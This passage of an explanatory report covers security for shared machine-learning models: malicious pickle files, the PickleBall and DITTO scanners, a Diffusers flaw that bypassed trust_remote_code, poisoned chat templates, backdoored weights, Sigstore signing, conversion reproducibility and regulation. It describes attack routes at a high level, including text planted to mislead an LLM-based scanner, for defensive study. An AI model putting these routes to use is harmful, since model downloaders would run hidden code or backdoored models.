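That share is probably higher than most users would see, because the researchers had chosen libraries that add their own components to standard models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files and found that 219 of them, or 15.4%, contained a model that PyTorch would reject. But people downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month, so the problem still affects many users.

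The affected libraries include flair, which analyses text. PyTorch's loader rejected all 18 flair models in the test, and flair turns off the loader's restriction, so its users have to rely on scanners. Hugging Face's scanner flagged suspicious imports in a flair model with over a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, the researchers had to read its operations and compare them with flair's source code, which few users would do.

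PickleBall automates this comparison. It starts from the library source code that defines a model, identifies all the objects the model contains, directly or indirectly, and records which functions Python needs to rebuild them. These functions form an approved list for that library, which took a median of 14 seconds to produce. When a user loads a model, PickleBall blocks any call to a function outside the list. If the file imports such a function, PickleBall substitutes a dummy that causes an error only when used. A harmless model can therefore still load if it contains an unused import left over from training.

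PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models. Of its 51 refusals, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, whose files refer to the same components by inconsistent names. For the other 14 libraries it loaded 182 of 189 models, or 96%, so much of the remaining problem may come from one family of models. The researchers first had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand because their analysis program could not read some newer Python features.

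A list of approved functions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because a function missing from the approved list causes a refusal to load the model, which the user notices, while one missing from the forbidden list can allow an undetected attack. An attacker might still find a harmful way to combine approved functions, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on models. They also did not try to address altered weights, so a backdoored model that uses only approved functions would load normally.

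### DITTO and the purpose of a function call

Lists of forbidden functions cause many false alarms because some functions, such as getattr, have both harmless and malicious uses. DITTO, a scanner that Qin and colleagues presented in October 2026, is meant to tell these uses apart by checking what a file does with each function.

DITTO first uses the normal machine learning library to find the pickle instructions in the file, so that it examines the same instructions a user's computer would run. It then simulates the loading process. When an instruction would import a function, call one or change an existing object, DITTO records what would have happened instead of carrying it out. Next it discards the steps unconnected to anything risky, which shortens the average record by 89%. Finally, it asks a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whether the remaining steps are consistent with rebuilding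 a model normally.

For one malicious model, 258 recorded steps were reduced to two, which showed the file passing a string of code to a function that runs it. DITTO reported the model as probably malicious and gave these two steps as evidence.

The test used 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The researchers took 336 of them from the PickleBall collection, with the RoBERTa file now counted as harmless. Most of the others were recent files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result.

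| Scanner | Files it could scan (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 s |

The percentages leave out files that a scanner could not read, which makes the older scanners look better than they were. None of the older scanners could read seven malicious files that other researchers had built, so PickleScan's 0% miss rate covers at most 85 of the 92 malicious files. ModelScan read 83 and missed seven of them, so it caught 76 of the 92, or 83%. A hub could treat every unreadable file as suspicious, but with ModelScan that would flag about 209 more harmless files.

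In this test, PickleScan caught every malicious file it could read, but it missed five in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, probably because the two studies counted its warnings differently. Qin and colleagues seem to have counted even warnings about unknown functions as alarms, which would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless files. Their figures imply nearly 100 false alarms on the harmless files from the PickleBall collection, compared with 16 in the other study.

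DITTO's result depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no real damage, but with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. Over three runs with the default model, DITTO produced 20 false alarms, and in seven of them the language model's explanation described harmless behaviour but its verdict was "likely malicious". An attacker might write text into the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is little evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

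The sample is also small and was not random, since most of the 92 malicious files came from the same earlier scans as in the PickleBall test. Even with a random sample of that size, a tool that found every malicious file could still miss about 3% of attacks overall.

DITTO would still greatly reduce a hub's false alarms. If a hub had a million pickle files, 100 of them malicious, PickleScan would wrongly flag about 287,000 at the rate in the table and DITTO about 7,000. Only about one in 70 of DITTO's alarms would be correct, but each would come with a short description of what the file does, which should make the alarm quicker to check. One computer would need about seven weeks to scan the million files, but a hub could divide the work among many.

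### What safetensors leaves open

Safetensors files cannot hold executable code, so there is no code in them to judge as safe or malicious. None of the pickle attacks in the PickleBall and DITTO tests would work in this format. But it covers only the weights, and the Python files, settings and chat template in a repository can still do harm.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound, uses the same "trust_remote_code" setting as Transformers to block Python files the user has not approved. In July 2026 the security company Zafran disclosed that a malicious repository could run its code in Diffusers even when the setting was off. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces all the variants of the flaw to a safety check that ran at a different point from loading.

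Diffusers loaded a model in two steps. It first downloaded the repository and stopped if it found custom code that the user had not agreed to run. It then read the settings again, worked out which Python file to use and ran it without repeating the check, so it could run code that the first step had not checked.

The check could miss harmful code in several ways. If the model was already on the user's disk, Diffusers skipped the download and therefore the check. A publisher could also change the settings between the check and the rest of the download, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests. That attack needed luck, but someone who controlled a popular repository could try many times. The format of the weights made no difference, because the harmful code was in a separate file.

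Zafran reported two flaws to Hugging Face on 19 March, and a GitHub user reported three related ones. Hugging Face fixed all five in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April according to Zaban and Shani and on 1 May according to Infosecurity Magazine. The fix was available almost three months before Zafran published its account on 27 July. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), explains that the check is now in the function that loads every Python file, whether from the hub or the user's disk. Diffusers has around seven million downloads a month, and users of older versions remain exposed until they update. Zaban and Shani report no attack that used the flaws.

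Transformers has a similar problem, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. A user may read a publisher's code, find it harmless and agree to run it, but some parts of Transformers then look up the newest version of that code again. If the publisher has changed it in the meantime, the library prints a warning but runs the new version anyway. Pinning the code to a specific version prevents this.

The flaw that Pluto Security disclosed in June was in the settings file itself. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Hugging Face had already fixed it in Transformers 5.3.0, released on 4 March. Leaving "trust_remote_code" off is still worthwhile, since it would have stopped the Qwen2 imitations that installed cryptocurrency miners. But the setting protects users only when the library enforces it, so they also need to keep the library up to date.

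No weight format can make a chat template harmless either, because the template's purpose is to change what the model reads. Nor can a weight format protect the model's output. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed only the settings and the wrapper, a script that prepares the model's input and processes its answer. In tests on 15 models, this changed what users saw without altering the weights.

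### How Sigstore signs a model

Scanners and safer formats do not establish who published a model. Model signing does, and it also lets a user check that the files have not changed since. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted Sigstore, a free signing system for open-source software, to models. The procedure has six steps:

1. The publisher's computer calculates a hash of every file in the repository and combines these into one hash for the whole model.
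2. The publisher logs in to an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the login.
3. The computer creates a new pair of keys, one secret and one public. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's identity, typically for ten minutes.
4. The computer signs the model's hash with the secret key, which the publisher never needs again.
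5. Sigstore records the hash, signature and certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones. It returns a proof that the entry is in the log.
6. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof with the model. A user recalculates the hash from the downloaded files and checks that everything matches.

A Sigstore key is useless to a thief after ten minutes, because its certificate has expired. With traditional signatures, a publisher has to protect the same secret key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign in the publisher's name until people learn to distrust it.

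The log helps publishers notice misuse. If somebody signs a model as Meta, the signature has to appear in the log to pass the usual checks. Meta can then find it, but only by searching the log for signatures it did not make. The log also lets users confirm that they received the same version as everyone else, not one prepared for them.

The proof in step 5 stays small even for a very large log. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. The proof that an entry is in the log contains only the neighbouring hash at each level. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof needs about 30 hashes.

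### What signing costs

Meiklejohn and colleagues measured hashing and signing on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory.

| Model | Size of repository | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.48 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 168 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 seconds (about 32 minutes) |

Hashing took almost all of the time for the larger models. Signing added only about half a second to the hashing time, and checking a signature added about six milliseconds.

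The largest repository in the table is 76 times the size of the smallest but took about 1,300 times as long. The smallest fits in the server's memory, which is much faster to read than disk. At the speed measured for the largest model, hashing the 30 GB would take about 25 seconds. That is probably a better estimate for a user checking a model that is not yet in memory, and it is still short compared with the download time.

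Time matters more to a company that wants to check its copy of a model every time it loads, in case an employee or intruder has altered it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their system hashes the model on the GPU as it loads and was up to 269 times faster than their baseline. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a much larger model in about a second by splitting its files into pieces, so part of the delay seems to come from hashing each file in a single pass. Hashing time is therefore a weak reason not to sign models, although few publishers sign them.

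### What a signature does not show

A valid signature shows which identity published which files, but not whether the model is safe. The malicious LiteLLM release of October was signed by the project's own release process.

An attacker can also sign with their own identity. The maker of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it as Open-OSS, and the signature would have been valid. The user has to know that OpenAI was the correct signer and refuse a model with a different signature or none. Software could check this automatically, but somebody must first give it the correct identity.

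Signing offers more protection if an attacker steals only a publisher's Hugging Face token. The attacker could replace the files but would need the publisher's Google or Microsoft login to sign them. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could confirm publishers' identities itself, so that uploads are signed automatically. More publishers would probably sign then. However, an attacker who took over a hub account might also be able to sign, though the log would still record the false signature.

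A publisher may also unknowingly sign a backdoored model if the backdoor came from poisoned data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers commit to their training data by publishing a short code computed from the complete list of training documents. A publisher could later prove that a particular document was or was not on the list without revealing the rest. If somebody discovered poisoned web pages, users could ask whether a model's list included them. The code alone would not prove that the publisher trained the model on exactly that data.

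### Files outside the signature

A signature covers only the files that went into the hash. If a publisher signs the weights alone, someone can change the chat template, the settings or a Python file without invalidating the signature. According to Arif and colleagues, developers commonly sign or hash model files but leave the accompanying text files open to change.

The tool from Meiklejohn and colleagues avoids the problem by hashing the whole folder, so changing one character of a template makes the check fail. It would have revealed the new templates if someone other than Mir2k had added them, but Mir2k owned the account and could have signed each version. A signature on the folder also does not cover a script that the user gets from another website.

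### Conversion after signing

Converting a model to a format such as GGUF changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches. The converter can sign the new file, but this signature shows only who converted it. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file just as easily.

To confirm that a converted file came from the original weights, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get an identical result. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories, and for 148 of them the original weights and any calibration data were in principle available. Calibration data are measurements of which weights matter most, and some converters use them to decide how to round. None of the 198 had a full record of the software that performed the conversion. The researchers tried to reproduce eight files, and the model card contained enough information for only one.

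Small details of the software can change a converted model because programs round differently. To calculate a × b + c, some programs round a × b before adding c, while others round only the final result. If a computer kept three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 would give 0 by the first method and 0.0001 by the second. Such small differences can change the scale the converter chooses for a whole block of weights. When Liu and Tsai converted the same model on two types of computer, the results differed in three of four formats.

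Changing one setting in the build of the conversion program made both computers produce matching files in all four formats, with no measurable effect on the quality of the model tested. People who convert models could therefore make their work checkable fairly easily by using this setting, recording the program's version and publishing their calibration data. When the researchers recalculated one model's calibration data from the same text, the numbers differed slightly, and converting the model with them changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights.

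Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, so that anyone can repeat it. This would expose a converter who tampered with the weights, but not a malicious original model like those Egashira and colleagues built.

Fine-tuning causes the same problem on a larger scale. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every fine-tuning or conversion step requires a new hash and a new signature. In a five-generation model family like Granite's, a user of the last model would need a signed record from each publisher along the way, and one missing record would break the chain. A fine-tuning run is also much harder to repeat exactly than a conversion.

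### The defences compared

The table sets these defences against the routes of attack, with altered weights and altered chat templates in one column.

| Defence | Malicious code | Altered weights or chat template | False or stolen identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner with a list of forbidden functions | Catches most known pickle attacks, but misses functions not on the list | No protection | No protection |
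| DITTO | Caught every malicious pickle file in its test; does not cover separate Python files | No protection | No protection |
| Restricted loader, including PickleBall | Blocked every malicious pickle file in the test, but refuses some harmless models | No protection | Limits what an impostor's pickle file can do |
| Safetensors | Opening the weights runs no code; Python files in the repository can still be harmful | No protection | No protection |
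| "trust_remote_code" off, in an up-to-date library | Blocks the publisher's Python files unless the library has an undiscovered flaw | No protection | Limits what an impostor's Python files can do |
| Signature on all files | Reveals code added after signing, but not code that the signer included | Reveals changes made after signing, but not a backdoor that was already there | Reveals an impostor if the user knows whose signature to expect; fails if the attacker can sign as the publisher |
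| Repeating a conversion | No protection against code in the original | Reveals weights that the converter changed, but not a backdoor in the original | No protection |

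## Why checks on models came later than checks on code

Programmers could sign software, look up its known flaws and list its components long before many companies downloaded models. Comparable checks for models now exist, but most arrived years later, and publishers rarely use them.

### How long the lag is

The table pairs a well-known check on software with its nearest counterpart for models. A component list names the parts that went into a product.

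| Check | Software | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public vulnerability records | CVE list of known flaws, 1999 | No settled system for weights | 27 years so far |
| Automatic scanning | npm checks packages for known flaws, 2018 | Protect AI scans Hugging Face, 2024 | 6 years |
| Signing | Microsoft's Authenticode, 1996 | First stable model-signing library, 2025 | 29 years |
| Component lists | SPDX format, 2011 | Machine learning version of the CycloneDX format, 2023 | 12 years |
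| Rules for publishers | Maven Central requires signatures on Java packages | Hugging Face had no position on signing in 2024 | Still open |

Checks on models were a little better than the dates make them look. Hugging Face had its own pickle scanner before Protect AI became involved, and it let publishers sign individual changes before 2025. Flaws in the software that loads models also get ordinary vulnerability records, as flaws in Diffusers did.

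Much of the gap exists because model hubs are newer than code registries. npm opened in 2010 and introduced its checks eight years later, whereas Hugging Face had hosted shared models for only about five years when Protect AI began scanning them. The newest kind of signing shows hardly any gap. PyPI started accepting Sigstore signatures in November 2024, less than five months before the stable library for signing models came out.

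Rebuilding is much further behind. Liu and Tsai cite tests of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, in which over 96% of packages came out identical when built twice under deliberately different conditions. That result took a decade of engineering. None of the 198 GGUF repositories in their audit contained enough information to repeat the conversion. Only 19 of the model cards named the version of the conversion program, and the GGUF format has no field for describing the computer and software that made the file. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Debian's tests measure whether a package can come out the same twice, while the GGUF audit covers only what publishers wrote down.

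### Who signs models

Gu and colleagues recommended in 2017 that model repositories require digital signatures. Nearly eight years later, on 4 April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable library for signing models. The library came from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. In June, OpenSSF (2025) published a common format for signatures, to which Google, Meta, Microsoft and others had contributed. Nvidia now uses that format to sign every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue.

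Meiklejohn and colleagues estimate that under 2% of models use Hugging Face's older signing system. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that many of the signatures don't work either. A signature can fail because the publisher never made the public key available, the key has expired, or the signature belongs to a different file.

| Registry | What it shares | Approach to signing | Sound signatures |
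|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | Required | 68.5% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Optional, with declining emphasis | 50.2% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | Optional, with a built-in tool | 100% |
| Hugging Face | Models | No position | 20.2% |

If 2% of models had signatures and a fifth of those were valid, a user could verify about four models in every thousand. A valid signature on Hugging Face covers only one change to the repository, and the publisher may have left the next change unsigned.

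By 2026 some large publishers were signing their models, but users seldom checked the signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) calls adoption by publishers "real", giving Nvidia as the example, but says that checking signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Companies describe their own practice more favourably. In JFrog's 2026 report, as summarised by daily.dev, 97% of enterprises claimed to have certified AI governance, yet nearly half needed a week or more to produce evidence that would satisfy an auditor. Certified governance could mean little more than a written policy, so the 97% figure doesn't show how many companies verify model files.

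### Files that nobody reads

Users may skip checks because they think of a model as data, like a photograph, and forget that it can run code. The way companies run their servers gives this explanation some support. Many use Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops programs across large groups of machines and can refuse to start a container image that lacks a valid signature. But the model usually arrives separately, as Kliukovkin explains. A helper program downloads it after Kubernetes has approved the image, and no standard step verifies the download. A company may therefore check its code and then load an unchecked model on the same machine.

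There are practical reasons for keeping models separate from code. Models are very large, come from different teams, and change on a different schedule. Most people in Digregorio and colleagues' survey did worry about harmful code when a program visibly turned off Keras's protection. Perhaps most developers know that a model file can run code but don't think of it when they load one.

Reviewers also can't read weights the way they read source code. Rahman and colleagues report that some companies ban ready-made binary files from their software, so that everything they use comes from a trusted build with a known origin. A company that applied this rule to weights could hardly use shared models.

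The fact that people can't read model weights explains well why nobody tests whole hubs for backdoors, but not why signatures came late, since a computer can sign a file that no person can read. Debian's finished packages are mostly unreadable too, and its engineers made them checkable by controlling and recording how they build them. People who convert models to GGUF could control and record their conversions in much the same way.

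### Habits, rules and incentives

Model sharing developed among researchers, who wanted colleagues to reuse their work quickly. Pickle was a convenient format for saving models, and the Caffe Model Zoo, where researchers shared them, was a wiki. The signing tools of the time would have slowed them down, for reasons that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. If a publisher signs the whole model as one block, correcting a settings file means signing everything again, and a user who needs one part has to download and verify the rest. If the publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine validly signed files that were never meant to go together. The 2025 model-signing library instead signs a single list of all the files' hashes.

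Research habits can't fully explain the delay. Companies already dominated the list of most downloaded models up to 2022, and large software companies had been signing their own programs for decades. Python programmers outside research also neglected to sign their packages while PyPI left signing optional.

A registry's rules seem to matter more. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that signing was nearly universal on Maven Central, which requires it, and declined on PyPI after the registry gave it less emphasis. Publishers who signed once tended to continue, so getting started is apparently the hardest part. On Docker Hub, where the registry's own tool handles the keys, every signature was sound. The study was not a controlled experiment, since the four registries serve different kinds of programmers and the researchers had to assume that publishers would otherwise behave alike. Still, the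 pattern is a good fit for Hugging Face, which had neither a signing requirement nor a dedicated signing tool.

A hub has limited reason to impose such a rule. It would have to pay for the system and might lose publishers who dislike extra steps, while the losses from a malicious model fall mostly on users. The free-riding described earlier makes users reluctant to pay too. Package registries have the same problem, so these incentives explain why people check too little in general, but not why models are further behind.

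Checks on models may have come later because large customers began making demands about software first. Practitioners at the meeting Rahman and colleagues describe said their companies required component lists from suppliers, mostly to comply with US government rules. Governments have only recently started writing similar rules for models.

### Repairs and the number of attacks

A vulnerability record usually names the faulty versions and the version that fixes them. Someone who finds a backdoor in a model's weights may be unable to supply either. The publisher might have to retrain the model to fix it, and it may be unclear which models derived from it kept the backdoor. In September 2024, Rahman and colleagues' participants still listed as open questions how to disclose model vulnerabilities and which files a model's hash should cover.

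This helps explain why weights have no counterpart to the CVE list, but not why the other gaps exist, because a hub can remove a malicious repository without repairing it, and a publisher can sign a model without any system for reporting faults.

Attacks through models were also rarer than attacks through packages, and they still are. According to daily.dev's summary, JFrog counted 495 malicious models on public hubs and 171,592 malicious package instances, about 350 times as many. The package figure may include several versions of the same package, and JFrog's scans of models would not reveal a backdoor in the weights. Even so, the difference was large enough to give security teams good reason to start with packages.

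Protections have often followed a well-known attack. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace the public logs of website certificates to the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates, and Sigstore to the SolarWinds attack. The timing for models is similar. Maruseac and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that OpenSSF had developed the model-signing library over the previous year, so work began not long after JFrog reported about 100 suspicious models in early 2024.

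Yet Schorlemmer and colleagues saw no effect on how many publishers signed, either from attacks or from new engineering standards that recommended signing. Both findings can be true, because an attack may persuade a few engineers to build a signing tool without persuading thousands of publishers to use it. The rarity of attacks is therefore a plausible reason why the tools came late, but the lack of rules better explains why so few people use them.

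### How well programmers check code

Checks on code are less thorough than the dates in the first table suggest. Schorlemmer and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 1,703 commercial codebases, which found an average of 595 open-source packages per project. At one package per working day, a developer would need about two and a half years to read them all, and most of the packages would have changed by then.

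Rahman and colleagues' participants said they had no reliable way to detect malicious changes, and one compared the task to a problem that no computer program can solve in general. Requiring a second reviewer doesn't work for the many projects with only one or two active maintainers. None of the companies automatically used OpenSSF's Scorecard, which rates a package's security practices, to choose components. Many collected component lists but had no clear way to use them. The lists often left out indirect dependencies, and recipients had to trust that the supplier's list was correct.

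The history of signatures on PyPI is an even closer parallel. For years PyPI let publishers upload signatures made with PGP, an older system in which publishers manage their own keys. Schorlemmer and colleagues cite a 2016 count in which only about 4% of projects listed a signature. A 2023 review found that many of the signatures could not be verified, for instance because the public key was missing. Meiklejohn and colleagues recount that PyPI's maintainers dropped the scheme that year. PyPI then had no replacement for about a year and a half, until it introduced signatures made with Sigstore.

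Few models on Hugging Face are signed, and many of the signatures are faulty, so it resembles the old PyPI much more than Maven Central. Models are far behind the best-run parts of open-source software, but not so far behind ordinary practice. PyPI's history also suggests that letting model publishers sign their models will achieve little if they have to manage keys and nobody checks the signatures.

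### The case against hurrying

The most reasonable opposing view, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues, is that supply chain attacks are not the most urgent problem with open models, that the tools are still too unstable to settle on protections, and that workable protections would cost too much. They reply that attackers are already exploiting the weaknesses, and that hubs should add signing themselves so that it doesn't have to be built into libraries that change quickly. They offer their own signing system as evidence that the cost is manageable.

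Later measurements support their answer on overhead. Kliukovkin measured how much time hashing adds on the server that downloads a model, where a delay leaves an expensive GPU idle. Hashing the model in a separate pass after the download added up to 53% to the delivery time. Hashing it as it arrived added less than 0.1%, because the processor could do the work while it waited for more data. He has proposed this method for KServe, a widely used program for running models on Kubernetes.

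A trial on Kaggle, Google's model hub, gives some support for having hubs sign models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signed each model during an ordinary upload, using the publisher's Kaggle identity, and then showed users whether the signature was valid. Publishers had no keys to manage or new commands to learn, so the prototype removed the obstacles that made PyPI's scheme fail. However, OpenSSF promotes this standard, and its account gives no figures for how many publishers or users took part.

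The case for signing models urgently is weaker. Attackers exploit model hubs, but in the main attacks reported in 2026 they uploaded files from their own accounts. Signing mainly protects against someone altering a trusted publisher's model, and the exposed tokens that Lasso found show only that such tampering is possible. A company with one security engineer could reasonably have that person work on packages first. The choice is easier for a hub, because one automatic system would serve all its users with little burden on each.

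### Who has a duty to check

Companies have plenty of official advice about shared models but few specific duties to check them. In March 2026 the US National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries joined the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) in issuing guidance on AI supply chains. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand edition, recommends file formats that cannot run code, hashes and signatures, component lists, and a register of tested and approved model versions. Each organisation decides which measures to adopt, and the guidance creates no legal duty.

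Some of the advice is also optimistic. The guidance lists fine-tuning among the "effective techniques" for reducing the risk of malicious changes, but adds that these techniques help only against some attacks. The long-lasting backdoor that Cui and colleagues built survived fine-tuning almost intact.

The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law, orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires and to require contractors to follow it. The framework must address supply chain risks, including poisoned data, and the law expressly counts model weights and training data as parts of a system. The framework will bind companies that develop, run, store or host these systems only once the secretary amends the procurement rules or takes similar action.

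Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes where possible, and named CMMC, the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors. But on 13 July 2026 the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department) suspended the second phase of CMMC for a review meant to lower barriers for smaller suppliers. Contractors must still assess themselves under the first phase, and the department continues to enforce an existing federal security standard.

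Suppliers to civilian agencies already have a loose contractual duty to vet their subcontractors. On 19 October 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, put into effect a clause on language models that handle government data. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must make their best efforts to investigate the subcontractors who design, develop or operate the system. They must also report, within 72 hours of discovery, security incidents that may affect government data.

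Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor may be held responsible for a model it doesn't control. But the contractor can show diligence through a subcontractor's written assurances and existing audits, so it might comply without examining a model file. A stranger who uploads a model to Hugging Face has no contract with the people who download it and is probably not a subcontractor.

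European law comes closer to requiring a check on the model itself. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to have appropriate measures against poisoned training data and tampering with "pre-trained components". These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for such uses. The Act also exempts many publishers of open models from having to give technical documentation to companies that build on them, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls a systemic risk. A company that builds on an open model may therefore have to guard against tampering without being entitled to the documents that would help it do so.

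The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers a wider range of products. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of software and connected devices must take due care that third-party components, including free ones written by volunteers, do not make their products insecure. A downloaded model would probably count as a component. The small company whose assistant answers questions on its own website would probably fall outside all of these rules, because it isn't a government contractor, its assistant makes no high-risk decisions, and it doesn't sell the assistant as a product.
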